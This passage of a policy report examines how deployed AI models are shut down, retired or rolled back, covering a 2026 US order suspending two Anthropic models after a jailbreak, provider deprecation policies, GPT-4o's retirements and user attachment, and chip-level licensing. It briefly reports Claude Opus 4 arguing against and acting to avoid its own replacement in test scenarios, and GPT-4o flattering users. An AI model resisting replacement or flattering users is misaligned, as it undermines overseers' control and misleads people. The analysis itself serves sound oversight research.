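| Mixed | High-impact AI in US agencies | 3 April 2026 | Some agencies complied, some reclassified systems and a few appear to have missed the deadline |

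This table is a poor basis for estimating how often expiry dates work. It contains only five end dates, two of which belong to the same EU exemption, and the selection is biased towards disputes. Journalists and campaigners follow a fight over surveillance closely, but a company that closes a small pilot on schedule may attract no attention. Uneventful shutdowns are therefore probably more common than the table suggests. The absence of permanent permissions is also weak evidence, since all the dates fell between 2024 and 2026 and lawmakers may still make some of these systems permanent.

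The dates and vote counts are more reliable than the claims about effects. Official documents record most of the EU's decisions, but much of the argument about how the lapse affected child protection comes from organisations that wanted a particular result. The French account also relies partly on an opponent of the technology.

None of the cases involves a general-purpose model that thousands of businesses have built into their own software. Message scanning comes closest in scale, but the companies that lost the exemption ran the scanning tools themselves, so they could keep them on or switch them off, as Facebook did in 2020, without anyone else's cooperation. A provider whose model runs on its customers' machines may not be able to switch it off.

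## Can a deployed model be switched off everywhere?

A provider can switch off a model on its own servers within hours, and in June 2026 Anthropic did this worldwide with two of its models. Providers have no direct control over private copies or downloaded open-weight models.

### What switching off involves

Each request to a hosted model includes an account key and the model's name, such as "claude-fable-5". The provider's servers check the key, look up the name and pass the request to machines that have the model loaded. To switch the model off, the provider blocks the name, and later requests either fail or go to a different model. Scheduled retirements work the same way. The model file stays in storage, so the provider can reverse the change quickly.

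Many customers buy access from a cloud company instead of from the model's provider. Amazon's cloud business, AWS, offered Fable 5 both through Anthropic's own platform on AWS and through Amazon Bedrock, which keeps customers' data within AWS (AWS, 2026). To stop a model on a service like Bedrock, the provider has to ask the cloud company to block it. Smaller resellers buy from the cloud company and sell to customers the provider may not know about. But a reseller that only forwards requests loses the model when its supplier does, so the provider doesn't need to find the reseller.

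A private copy is harder to switch off. The customer has to shut down the program that runs the model, then delete the model file from every machine and backup, along with any version the customer has fine-tuned (trained further on its own data). If the copies are encrypted, destroying the key makes them all unreadable at once. On an isolated network, someone has to do this work on site, and an authority has to either inspect the site or trust the customer's report that it was done.

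Anthropic described these limits in court during its dispute with the Pentagon, which had moved to stop using its models. AI News' *Anthropic denies it could sabotage AI tools during war* (2026) quotes Ramasamy, speaking for the company, as stating that Anthropic has no remote "kill switch" and cannot log into the department's systems to disable a model. It could supply updates only with the approval of the government and its cloud provider. Newsday reported that Anthropic later told an appeals court it could not manipulate Claude in classified military networks. Anthropic had an interest in saying so because it was trying to show that it posed no risk of sabotage, but its account fits how isolated networks work.

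Open-weight models are hard even to count because people modify and republish them. Some fine-tune a model and publish the result under a new name. Others compress it by storing each parameter less precisely. A model with 70 billion parameters takes up about 140 gigabytes at 16 bits per parameter but only 35 at 4 bits, which is small enough to fit on a well-equipped desktop computer. Each change produces a different file, so a search for exact copies of the original would miss the altered versions. Some licences, such as Apache 2.0, are also irrevocable, so the developer has no contractual right to demand that users stop.

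*Deployment corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023) leaves open models out of its plan for dealing with dangerous AI after release because the restrictions would be "largely unenforceable". An authority can't enforce restrictions on every copy, but it can still act against the distributors and users it can identify. It can order websites to remove the files, forbid cloud companies to offer the model, and inspect a hospital that uses a medical product built on it. An expiry date could therefore end most regulated use of an open-weight model while private use continued.

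### Restrictions short of a shutdown

O'Brien and colleagues, then at the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, identified five kinds of response for companies that discover a danger only after releasing a model. They called these responses deployment corrections.

| Kind | Examples |
|---|---|
| User-based restrictions | Block particular people or groups, or serve only an approved list |
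| Access frequency limits | Cap requests per hour, the number of users or the number of apps built on the model |
| Capability or feature restrictions | Filter outputs, reduce how much text the model can process at once, or stop customers fine-tuning it |
| Use case restrictions | Ban high-stakes uses, or cut the model off from the web and other tools |
| Shutdown | Withdraw the model, power off its machines, destroy the files, or bar its return until an independent review |

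A company can combine these measures. In one of the report's invented scenarios, criminals and political operatives misuse a model that can work through long tasks by itself. The company lowers the hourly prompt limit for everyone except approved customers, such as emergency services and energy firms. This works only if the company has identified those customers in advance. It usually knows who pays for access, but it may not know who uses the apps its customers have built.

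The paper warned that all of this would become harder as more people came to depend on a model and some used it for more sensitive work. A shutdown could then break users' software, send them to competitors and, in some industries, lead to deaths. Customers and shareholders, and possibly regulators, would give the company reasons not to act. Earlier withdrawals had been easier. Microsoft pulled its Tay chatbot after 16 hours and Meta pulled its Galactica model after three days, before much other software could depend on either.

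The report's main remedy is to agree on a fallback before anything goes wrong. Customers might switch to an older model, ordinary software or human staff, and their contracts would state that the developer may restrict the model. The report also advises developers to exempt emergency shutdowns from their uptime guarantees. Otherwise, a developer might have to choose between paying compensation and bringing back a dangerous model. For some tasks, the report cautions, it may be safer to limit the AI's role from the start than to rely on a fallback.

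In 2024, California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required developers of the largest models to be able to promptly shut down the models and modified versions under their control. Developers would also have had to consider whether a shutdown could disrupt critical infrastructure. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill that September.

Federal policy has focused on the period before release. An executive order of June 2026 set up a voluntary scheme for developers to let the US government examine their most advanced models for up to 30 days before trusted partners receive them (Sobhan, 2026, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*). Ten days after President Trump signed the order, the government used a much older power to take two models off the market.

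### The June 2026 shutdown

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. Both run on the same underlying model, which is exceptionally good at finding and exploiting software flaws. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Fable 5 had strong safeguards so that the public could use it, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went only to a few partners for defensive security work.

Researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, then found a jailbreak, a way around some of Fable's safeguards. On 11 June, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned it to White House officials on a call about something else. According to *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026), the officials encouraged him to tell Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, and he did so the same day.

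*How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (Axios, 2026) cites a source at Anthropic who said a government official called the company at 1 p.m. Eastern Time on 12 June and gave it 90 minutes to take both models down. The formal order came at 5:21 p.m. in a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. It required Anthropic to obtain a licence before giving any foreign national, anywhere in the world, access to the models "until further notice". *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (News Times, 2026), a republished Bloomberg report, says the letter threatened criminal and civil penalties.

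The order restricted only foreigners' access to the models. Because US export rules can treat giving technology to a foreigner inside the country as an export, the order covered foreign residents and even Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone, including the Americans the order did not restrict.

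The shutdown reached other suppliers that evening. At 9:26 p.m., AWS told customers that Anthropic had asked it to revoke access for all users in all regions, according to a copy of the notice in Pingoru's *Amazon Web Services incident* (2026). Users had lost Fable 5 by about 10 p.m. At 10:25 p.m., about five hours after the letter, APIYI (2026), a reseller that got the model through AWS, announced that it had paused supply. The State of AI's *The Amazon phone call that switched off Fable 5* (2026) also lists Microsoft's cloud and the coding tool GitHub Copilot among the services that lost the model. It reports that running sessions began to fail, while new requests fell back to another model without any obvious notice.

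Restoring access took longer and happened in stages. On 26 June, Lutnick let organisations on an approved list, including their foreign employees, use Mythos 5, and reserved the right to change the list "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). The list had more than 100 US companies and federal agencies, according to Bove's *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (2026). Fable 5 remained off.

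The government lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, 18 days after imposing them, and Fable 5 returned the next day. Anthropic had to arrange its return to the cloud services separately, but Classmethod's *Testing the Resumed "Claude Fable 5" on Amazon Bedrock* (2026) found it working there on 1 July.

In his final letter, Lutnick wrote that Anthropic had agreed to look for and address security risks, work with the government on procedures for current and future models, and report malicious activity. The models came back without an end date, but Sobhan reported that the department could reimpose the controls if circumstances changed or Anthropic did not keep these promises.

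### The government's reasons and Anthropic's objections

In his letter, Lutnick did not explain why the controls were necessary. He cited laws that let the government control civilian technology an adversary's military could use for intelligence. Officials gave their reasons to journalists and on social media instead.

David Sacks, who advises the White House on AI, wrote that a partner trusted by both sides had found the jailbreak and that the administration had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix it or withdraw the model. Sacks said Amodei refused, according to Fortune's *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (2026). Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* reports that Sacks worried the model's hacking abilities would reach "people who shouldn't have them". Another official told Axios that the government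 did not see other companies' models as national security threats because none exceeded the level that Mythos had set.

The government had also begun to doubt Anthropic's judgement about who should have the technology. The White House said that Mythos had reached a foreign organisation with direct ties to the Chinese Communist Party. According to Herrera and Nolan, officials had approved a list of 111 organisations for access, and Anthropic later told the officials that it had added about 50 more. In Axios' *They screwed us* (2026), an official complained that Anthropic knew a jailbreak was possible and released Fable anyway. Anthropic had lent this argument some support by warning that the underlying model was too dangerous for general release without safeguards.

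Anthropic disputed much of this account. A source close to the company said it had told the government about the release several times beforehand and heard no objection, and that it had never refused to resolve the problem. A source close to Anthropic also said it had cut off a global telecoms company's access to Mythos when officials asked.

On the jailbreak itself, Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) argued that the technique was narrow and that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could already produce the same results. No provider could probably make a model completely resistant to jailbreaks, the company added, so applying this standard to everyone would essentially halt new releases. It accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments, but wanted a process set out in statute that was transparent,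 fair and based on technical facts. (Amodei had discussed the need for ways to recall dangerous models at a Senate hearing in 2023, O'Brien and colleagues note.)

The two sides still give conflicting accounts of whether Anthropic refused to act before the order. There is more evidence on how serious the jailbreak was, and most of it favours Anthropic. Katie Moussouris, a security executive who read Amazon's report after Anthropic shared it with her, said the response seemed "way out of line" with the findings. Anthropic's later tests found that several weaker models could match what Fable had done. The company also wrote that government researchers had tested its old and new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. However, the test results and the researchers' verdict both come from Anthropic's own account, and officials may have had reasons they did not publish.

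The legal basis was also in doubt. Charlie Bullock, a researcher at the legal think tank LawAI, told Herrera and Nolan that the order was "on very shaky legal ground" because Congress had not designed these powers for models that people use over the internet. Four members of Congress, two from each party, wrote to Lutnick on 18 June to ask what evidence the department had, who would decide whether to restore access, and whether open-weight models still in public use had the same capability (Rep. Liccardo's office, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*, 2026). If they did, the order had removed the copies that the government could reach and left the capability available elsewhere.

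A restriction much milder than a shutdown and Anthropic's promises to the government ended the dispute. Anthropic trained a new filter that blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases, though it also interrupts ordinary coding work more often. A company can add a filter while a model is running, so the safety problem alone did not require 18 days without the model. Officials could reply that Anthropic might not have moved so quickly, or promised so much, if its product had stayed on sale.

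Anthropic also began drafting a common scale for jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The scale would score how much a jailbreak adds to existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, and how easy it is to use and to find. For the most severe cases, Anthropic promised to start countermeasures as soon as it confirmed their severity. This resembles the thresholds O'Brien and colleagues recommended in 2023, but Anthropic did not set a score at which it would withdraw a model.

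### Why some early users still had Mythos

Bloomberg was the original source of reports that some companies kept access to Mythos during the shutdown. Several companies told its reporters they could still use a preview version older than Mythos 5, according to Heise's *Anthropic's AI Mythos*. Only the security consultancy Dragos and the network company Cisco confirmed this officially, and Anthropic declined to comment. Other participants in the same programme, including the EU's cybersecurity agency, lost their access.

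The companies therefore had an earlier model and had not found a way to keep Mythos 5 running. Anthropic described the order as covering only Mythos 5 and Fable 5, but Lutnick's letter used the looser phrase "the Mythos or Fable models", which could arguably include the preview. The same problem could arise when an authorization expires. If the authorization names one version, a provider may argue that it doesn't cover a closely related model, and users may notice little difference between the two.

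### An easy test in some respects

Anthropic disabled Fable 5 after three days of public use, the same length of time that Galactica lasted. Customers had had little time to build products around it or retrain staff. Claude Opus 4.8, Anthropic's previous best general model, stayed online, and AWS told customers they could keep using it "in full confidence". Anthropic wrote of a model "deployed to hundreds of millions of people", but that figure is a much better measure of how many people could use the model than of how many relied on it.

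The complaints were also mostly about lost opportunities. More than a hundred technology and security executives, from companies including Adobe, Zoom and Google, asked the government to lift the ban because it had taken the best models away from people defending computer systems. In Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic’s AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* (2026), Camille Stewart Gloster, a former White House cyber official, said the halt cut short a period of experimentation. These losses mattered because attackers kept working in the meantime.

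The government was also in an unusually strong position because it was dealing with a single American company that controlled every official route to the models and faced criminal penalties. An authority elsewhere could probably stop such a model only in its own market, by having the provider block users there, as OpenAI once did in Italy. After the events of June, some European lawmakers called Washington's power over the models a "kill switch" and wanted Europe to have its own AI, Sobhan reported. Governments that seek this independence may prefer private copies or open-weight models, but these would make it harder for them to enforce their own expiry dates.

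### Licences that run out by themselves

A technical licence could stop a private copy on a set date without anyone visiting the site. One version of the idea, called offline licensing, puts the check inside the chip that runs the model. It relies on a digital signature. The licensing body holds a secret key that creates signatures, and each chip contains a matching public key that can check them but cannot forge them. Renewal would work roughly like this:

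1. The chip generates a random number and gives it to the owner along with the chip's serial number.
2. The owner sends both numbers to the licensing body, over the internet or on a memory stick.
3. If the owner still has permission, the body signs a small file that contains the two numbers and an allowance, such as 30 days of running time or a fixed number of calculations.
4. The chip checks the signature and the numbers, adds the allowance to a protected counter and counts down as it works. At zero, it stops or slows sharply until a new licence arrives.

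The serial number prevents an owner from using one licence on many chips, and the random number prevents them from reusing an old one. The chip must also reject older versions of its own control software, or the owner could install a version that lacks the check.

A licence for a fixed number of calculations is easier to protect than one with an expiry date, because an owner can set a clock back, but it limits work instead of time. If a chip can perform a thousand trillion calculations a second, a licence for about 2.6 × 10²¹ calculations would last 30 days at full speed and 75 days at 40% of that speed. To enforce an expiry date, the chip needs either a clock that the owner cannot alter or licences small enough that using them past the date doesn't matter.

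The signature checks and protected memory in these designs are ordinary technology, and Intel has sold server processors with extra features that a signed licence unlocks. In 2024, the researcher James Petrie proposed adding offline licensing to existing AI chips by updating their built-in software. He estimated that this could take less than a year for chips with the right security features, which Nvidia's H100 appeared to have. But an owner with the right equipment could attack the chip physically. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (2025) proposes putting thousands of separate checking circuits in each chip, so that disabling a few would not be enough to bypass the check. This would require new chips, so it would not work on those already in use.

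Both were only proposals, and chip makers have a commercial reason to resist them, since foreign customers may not want hardware that another government can disable. Nvidia said in August 2025 that its chips had no kill switches and should not have them. A working scheme would also need an institution to issue the licences and protect the secret key, because anyone who stole the key could license any chip.

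A chip licence is an imprecise way to end one permission because it stops everything on the chip. If a hospital's authorization for a scan-reading model expired, disabling the chip might also stop the hospital's dictation software. A licence on the model itself would be more precise. The provider could deliver the model encrypted and release the key only to a protected part of the chip, for a limited time. When the key expired, the model would stop and the other software would keep running. This works only if the customer never gets a readable copy, so it cannot help with open-weight models that people have already downloaded.

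Technical licences suit expiry better than revocation because the issuer knows an expiry date in advance. Suppose a hospital's permission ends on 1 June and its isolated machines normally receive 30-day licences. At the renewal on 20 May, the issuer can grant 12 days instead. But if the issuer grants the usual 30 days and the authority revokes the permission on 21 May, the hospital could keep the model running until 19 June.

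The same mechanism would stop a safe system if the licensing body were late with a renewal, as the Nuclear Regulatory Commission was with Indian Point. The body could keep the system running by issuing short licences while it finished its review. Unlike the continuation rule that kept the reactors running, this would require the body to approve each extension, and an office that is behind with its reviews may be behind with its licences too.

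## How do AI companies retire models, and how do users respond?

AI companies regularly switch off models that people still use, mostly to free computers for newer models, without any authority telling them to. Anthropic's *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025) explains that the cost and complexity of keeping models available grow roughly in proportion to the number of models the company serves.

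### From notice to shutdown

A planned retirement usually begins with a notice to developers whose software uses the model. The notice gives a shutdown date and recommends a replacement. Many companies then close the old model to new customers. After the shutdown date, requests to the model fail. In a typical notice, listed in *Model deprecations*, Anthropic announced on 30 September 2026 that Claude Sonnet 4.5 would retire on 30 November and recommended Sonnet 5.5.

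Companies arrange these steps differently. Microsoft, whose cloud offers models from OpenAI and others, sets a retirement date when it launches a model, normally 18 months ahead. It names the official replacement only 90 to 120 days before retirement, because a model chosen earlier might be outdated by the time customers had to switch. Under AWS's *Model lifecycle* policy for Amazon Bedrock, new customers can't adopt a model once the notice period begins, and existing customers may lose access if they don't use the model for 15 days. Google blocks new access one month before retirement. OpenAI promises the notice periods below unless safety or compliance requires a faster stop, and Microsoft can also retire a model in an emergency. These promises would not have protected customers from the stop the US government ordered in June 2026.

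| Company | Notice | New customers | After the retirement date |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | At least 6 months; 3 months for specialised variants and image models; sometimes 2 weeks for previews | No general closing date | Some developers may be able to buy dedicated capacity |
| Anthropic | At least 60 days for publicly released models | Anthropic advises against deprecated models, but they still work | Anthropic keeps the model file |
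| Google Cloud | No fixed minimum; Google announces the date once the next stable version is out | Blocked 1 month before | Requests fail |
| Microsoft Foundry | Date set at launch; reminder at least 60 days before | Blocked 12 months after launch | No extensions; standard deployments move to a replacement |
| AWS Bedrock, models launched since 7 September 2026 | 6 months or 45 days, depending on the model | Blocked when notice begins | Requests fail unless the customer has a private arrangement with the provider |

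AWS's *Model lifecycle (Legacy)* describes different terms for Bedrock's older models. They stay available for at least 12 months after launch, and customers get six months' notice before retirement. The provider may raise the price for the last three months or more, which gives customers a reason to leave before the deadline.

A model may remain available on other platforms after its developer retires it. Anthropic retired Claude Opus 4.1 on its own platform on 5 August 2026, but Bedrock customers can use it until 8 January 2027. Bedrock also offered Claude 3.5 Sonnet in parts of Asia until November 2026, more than a year after Anthropic had retired it.

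### Dated versions and moving names

Developers can often call the same model by two names. For example, "gpt-5-mini-2025-08-07" refers to one fixed version, while the provider can switch "gpt-5-mini" to a newer version. Software that uses the dated name behaves fairly consistently until the provider shuts that version down, and then it fails, while software that uses the undated name may keep working, but its answers can change whenever the provider switches versions.

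Even experienced developers can find this confusing. In *Clarification needed*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, one asked whether "gpt-5-mini" would survive the shutdown of the dated version. OpenAI's current list schedules both to shut down on 11 December 2026. The recommended replacement can also change during the notice period. In August, OpenAI's *Deprecations* recommended GPT-5.6 Sol as the replacement for GPT-5, but the current list recommends GPT-6.1 Sol, so a team that finished its tests in the summer would have tested a model that OpenAI no longer recommends.

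Microsoft replaces models automatically for many customers. On 31 March 2026, it moved standard deployments of two GPT-4o versions to GPT-5.1. Customers can refuse such upgrades, but then their software stops working when the model retires.

For a hospital with a certified system, a silent model replacement could be worse than a failure. If the certificate covers the system as tested with one model, and the provider redirects that model's name to a different model, the system could fall outside the certificate without anyone at the hospital changing anything.

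### How long models last

Eleven retired Claude models have a date in their names. Counting from that date, which is usually close to the release, they lasted between 12 and 25 months on Anthropic's own platform, with a median of 14. Google retired both versions of Gemini 1.5 Pro exactly a year after their release. OpenAI has kept some models much longer, but its newer ones have shorter lives. It scheduled 40 months for its June 2023 version of GPT-4, 29 for the first version of GPT-4o and 16 for GPT-5. In its June 2026 schedule, Microsoft gave GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 only 12 months each.

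If hosted models stayed available for as long as the median Claude model, a product built on one would have to change models about three times during a four-year EU certificate. Its developer would often have little time to prepare. Anthropic gave about six months' notice for the models it deprecated in the first half of 2025, but every notice it issued in 2026 was for 60 to 62 days.

Companies sometimes postpone a model's retirement date. Google first planned to retire Gemini 2.5 Pro on 17 June 2026 and later changed this to 16 October at the earliest. It also postponed an image model's retirement by five and a half months, to March 2027, according to its *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform release notes*. A company can make such a change by editing a web page, whereas EU lawmakers had to pass a new law each time they extended the message-scanning exemption.

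### The two retirements of GPT-4o

OpenAI launched GPT-4o in May 2024 and kept it as ChatGPT's default for 451 days, longer than any other model except possibly the original, according to *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Wu, 2026). On 7 August 2025, OpenAI launched GPT-5 and began removing GPT-4o and several other models from ChatGPT, with "no deprecation period at all" (Willison, 2025, *The surprise deprecation of GPT-4o for ChatGPT consumers*). During the GPT-5 launch demonstration, OpenAI had GPT-4o write its own eulogy.

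Many users complained on Reddit and X. The next day, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote on Reddit that GPT-4o would return for subscribers to the Plus plan. By 12 August all paying users had it back, and Altman promised "plenty of notice" before any future retirement. But paying users who selected GPT-4o did not always get it. In September, the head of ChatGPT confirmed that the system could switch to another model during a sensitive or emotional conversation.

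On 29 January 2026, OpenAI gave users 15 days' notice that it would remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February. OpenAI (2026) said it had previously brought the model back because some users needed more time to switch and preferred its warmth. It said it had since improved the personality of newer models, and that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day.

Fortune (2026) estimated that this percentage still amounted to about 100,000 people, assuming 100 million daily users. The number may have been higher, since Willison had put weekly users at 700 million the previous August. The percentage is also a poor measure of how popular GPT-4o was among people who could choose it, because OpenAI had restored it only for paying users and had made GPT-5 the default.

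According to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*, organisations on the Business, Enterprise and Edu plans could keep using GPT-4o until 3 April in Custom GPTs, which are versions of ChatGPT set up for a particular purpose. OpenAI automatically moved everyone else's existing conversations to newer models.

Developers kept their access in August 2025 and lost it later in stages.

| GPT-4o version for developers | Notice given | Shutdown date | Notice period |
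|---|---|---|---|
| chatgpt-4o-latest | 18 November 2025 | 17 February 2026 | 91 days |
| May 2024 version | 22 April 2026 | 23 October 2026 | 184 days |
| August and November 2024 versions | 14 October 2026 | 14 January 2027 | 92 days |

The name "chatgpt-4o-latest" referred to the version of GPT-4o that ChatGPT used. Wu notes that OpenAI never released a fixed copy of that version's later form. OpenAI shut off access through that name four days after removing GPT-4o from ChatGPT. The newest version that developers could still call was from November 2024, so users who hoped to keep their familiar assistant through other software could get only an older version.

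The last notice appears to break OpenAI's policy of giving at least six months' notice for generally available models. OpenAI's list includes no safety or compliance reason for the shorter period. One thread on OpenAI's developer forum is a complaint that the shutdown came "without required notice".

### Research on users who lose a model

*Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) examines the August protest through 1,482 English posts on X with the hashtag #keep4o, dated 6 to 14 August 2025. Two researchers read every post and marked which of ten themes it contained. About 27% of posts expressed attachment to GPT-4o as a companion, and about 13% described practical dependence, such as a creative business built around it; 6.3% expressed both. More than half fitted none of the themes.

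Lai also searched the posts for language about losing a choice and compared it with language about users' rights. Lai concludes that forcing the change on users was a key reason individual complaints became a collective protest. The evidence is weaker than that wording suggests because, as Lai acknowledges, the posts show only which kinds of language appeared together. The sample came from just 381 accounts, all of which had used a protest hashtag, so the posts help explain why some people objected but can't show what share of ChatGPT's users did.

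Wu followed the same hashtag for longer, from August 2025 to March 2026, and gathered 61,846 original posts in several languages. Wu defined categories and used GPT-4o mini, a smaller OpenAI model, to sort the posts into them. In many posts, users went beyond demanding access and discussed whether the replacement was adequate, how the model had changed while it was still available, and how OpenAI should manage retirements. This suggests that people who use a model for conversation may not see a successor with better test scores as a replacement.

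In 2023, the companion app Replika removed erotic roleplay but kept the service running. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) summarises a study comparing Reddit posts from before and after that change with reactions to the arrival of GPT-5. Both updates provoked a backlash, but Replika users expressed more sadness, used more language associated with poor mental health and more often described the companion's personality as completely gone. In both groups, people who described the chatbot as an attachment partner were more likely to show signs of distress.

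The same researchers asked Replika users how they would feel about losing their companion, compared with losing a pet, a car, a favourite app or brand, a voice assistant or a game character. Users expected to mourn the companion more than anything else except the pet. They did not expect to be noticeably more disappointed by losing it, so the difference was specific to grief. These answers were predictions, and people may recover faster than they expect.

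When an entire companion service closes, users can't keep even a changed version of their companion. Lai describes a study by Banks of the shutdown of Soulmate, another companion app. Some users experienced the shutdown as a death, while others saw it as the deletion of software. Some tried to recreate the companion's personality on another service. People who thought that personality could exist elsewhere found it easier to imagine moving than those who thought the companion belonged to one app.

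*"Death" of a Chatbot* (2026), a study of online companion communities, found that users who chose to end the relationship themselves showed more closure, while those who believed a change could be reversed often got stuck in repeated attempts to fix it. If users react the same way when a public permission expires, a series of last-minute extensions could be harder on attached users than one firm date announced well in advance. But the study was a qualitative analysis of what people wrote, and users who choose to leave may have been less attached to begin with. Even before a permission expires, users may find that a companion has changed. In a Reddit community that *My Boyfriend is AI* (2025) analysed, about 22% of discussions about models mentioned a companion's personality drifting even though the model version had not changed.

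Users' attachment to a model can be a reason to withdraw it as well as to keep it. OpenAI acknowledged before the first retirement that GPT-4o had sometimes failed to recognise signs of delusion or emotional dependency, and it later presented lower emotional reliance as an improvement in GPT-5. But Willison notes that someone who already relies on a model for life advice can be hurt when it disappears without warning. If an authority let a chatbot's authorization expire because it made users dependent, the shutdown would most upset the people the authority wanted to protect.

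### Files kept after retirement, and a company sold

Anthropic has promised that, for at least as long as it exists, it will preserve the parameters of every model it has publicly released. It also interviews each model before retirement and records any preferences the model expresses. It does this partly because Claude Opus 4, in fictional test scenarios, argued against its own replacement and, when it had no other option, took harmful actions to avoid it. Anthropic hopes these measures will make such behaviour less likely.

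Claude Opus 3 is the only model so far to remain available under this approach. Anthropic formally retired it on 5 January 2026 but still offers it to paying users of its app and, on request, to developers. Anthropic's *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3* does not promise to keep other models available. Storing a retired model costs little, but serving it to the public takes computers that the company wants for newer models.

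A promise tied to a company's lifetime also ends if the company fails. Character.AI, a companion service whose users talk to invented characters, announced bankruptcy on 12 October 2026 after lawsuits over the deaths of underage users, according to Futurism's *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy* (2026). In early December, a buyer won the platform at auction with a bid of more than $32 million, subject to court approval. Character.AI's *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026) states that the service will keep running and that adult users' data will move to the new owner, but that the accounts and data of under-18s will not be transferred.

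The buyer has a commercial reason to keep the service going, because a companion platform is worth little without its users. But the new owner could change the model behind a character, so the character might behave differently even if the service continues. Attorneys general from 42 states had also objected to a sale of users' chats, TechSpot reported in *42 state attorneys general move to block Character.AI's sale of user chats* (2026). Those chats help make a companion feel familiar, so a sale with stricter privacy protections would have given users less continuity.

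### Why a public expiry would be harder

A company can wait to retire a model until a successor is ready and most users have switched. It then probably loses little revenue, because customers who accept the successor keep paying. Switching can even save customers money. VentureBeat reported that when OpenAI told developers to stop using chatgpt-4o-latest, GPT-5.1 cost half as much as GPT-4o for the text developers sent and the same for the text they received.

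An authorization could expire when a product is at its most popular. If it covers a use, such as renewing prescriptions, the provider can't simply move users to a newer model, because that model would need authorization too. The provider could lose the whole market, and its users could lose the service rather than one version of it. So even a company that retires its own models every year would have good reason to fight an expiry.

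One advantage of public dates is that users can know them years ahead. GPT-4o's users had 15 days' notice, while a hospital with a newly certified system could have four or five years. But long notice helps only if users believe the date, and they learned from OpenAI's reversal in August 2025 that a protest could bring a model back within days.

OpenAI did not reverse the second retirement, although some users were still protesting. By then, it had offered GPT-4o only to paying users for six months, with a different model as the default, so few people still used it. An authority that waits for a permission to expire does nothing to reduce the number of users beforehand, and the provider has a strong incentive to keep signing up new ones until the last day.

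## Can a deployment go back to an earlier version?

A company that keeps its previous version can often restore it within days. Returning to a version from months earlier is harder because the company has usually changed the instructions, data and software around the model since then, and the old model may not work with them.

OpenAI quickly rolled back an update to GPT-4o in April 2025. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update, fully released by Friday 25 April, made the model flatter users and encourage their anger and impulsive decisions. Late on Sunday, staff changed the system prompt (the standing instructions a model receives with every conversation) to limit the harm. On Monday they began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours because they wanted to avoid causing new faults. OpenAI controlled the model, the servers and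 the app, and the old version had been in use only days before. A hospital or insurer whose permission expires may have none of these advantages.

### The parts that have to go back together

A system's configuration is the full set of parts that determine its behaviour. Lonkar (2026), in *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents*, lists the model, prompts, memory, tools, the logic that coordinates them and the rules that constrain them. Alenezi (2026), in *Reshaping the SDLC for Data- and AI-Centric Systems*, argues that companies should roll back the whole configuration because an old model may depend on old data and code. *Software Engineering for LLM-Based Agents* (2026) also lists permissions and approval policies among the things a company may need to record for each release.

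The search index is often the slowest part to restore. Many systems look up documents before they answer, using an embedding model that turns each text into a list of numbers. The index finds documents whose numbers are close to those of the question. Different embedding models produce numbers that don't match, so an old model can't search an index built with a new one. Changing the model normally means re-encoding every document and rebuilding the index (Vejendla, 2025). *Drift-Adapter*, Vejendla's paper, offers an alternative that translates new queries into the old format. In tests, it recovered 95–99% of the search performance of a full rebuild. Those tests covered upgrades, so a company returning to an earlier model would have to run its own. *When the Bill Falls* (2026) argues that in a complete migration, reusing an old index only postpones the re-encoding.

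An agent's memory is even harder to roll back. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) surveys 435 works on agents that keep information between tasks. It finds that researchers focus more on storing and retrieving that information than on governing or recovering it, and it calls rollback the rarest capability. *ChronoMem* (2026) proposes version control and rollback for agent memory.

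A rollback should leave some parts of a deployment unchanged. If an agent's memory is restored to its March state, the agent has no record of a payment it made in April and may make it again. Restoring an old snapshot can also bring back a password that the company has since cancelled, or personal data that a customer asked it to delete. The company therefore has to restore only parts of the old configuration, which produces a mix of old and current parts that nobody has run before.

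### How much behaviour changes between versions

Yu, Zuccon and Leelanupab (2026), in *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments*, gave identical prompts to successive versions of the same models. Each version graded how well a passage answered a search query, from 0 to 3, and the researchers compared its grades with human ones. The table shows how often the earlier version was right and its replacement was wrong when both were given the simpler of the two prompts.

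| Change of model | Right before, wrong after |
|---|---|
| Gemini 3.7 Flash to 3.8 Flash | 2.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash to 3.5 Flash | 4.8% |
| Llama 3 to Llama 3.1 | 6.7% |
| Llama 3.1 back to Llama 3 | 21.8% |
| Qwen 2.5 to Qwen 3 | 22.6% |
| GPT-4o Mini to GPT-5 Mini | 28.0% |

The paper describes these figures as shares of the first model's correct grades, but they match its accuracy scores only if they are shares of all grades. The losses are therefore larger than the paper's description implies. GPT-4o Mini graded about 58% of cases correctly, and GPT-5 Mini got nearly half of those wrong. Going back from Llama 3.1 to Llama 3 lost more than half of the newer model's correct grades.

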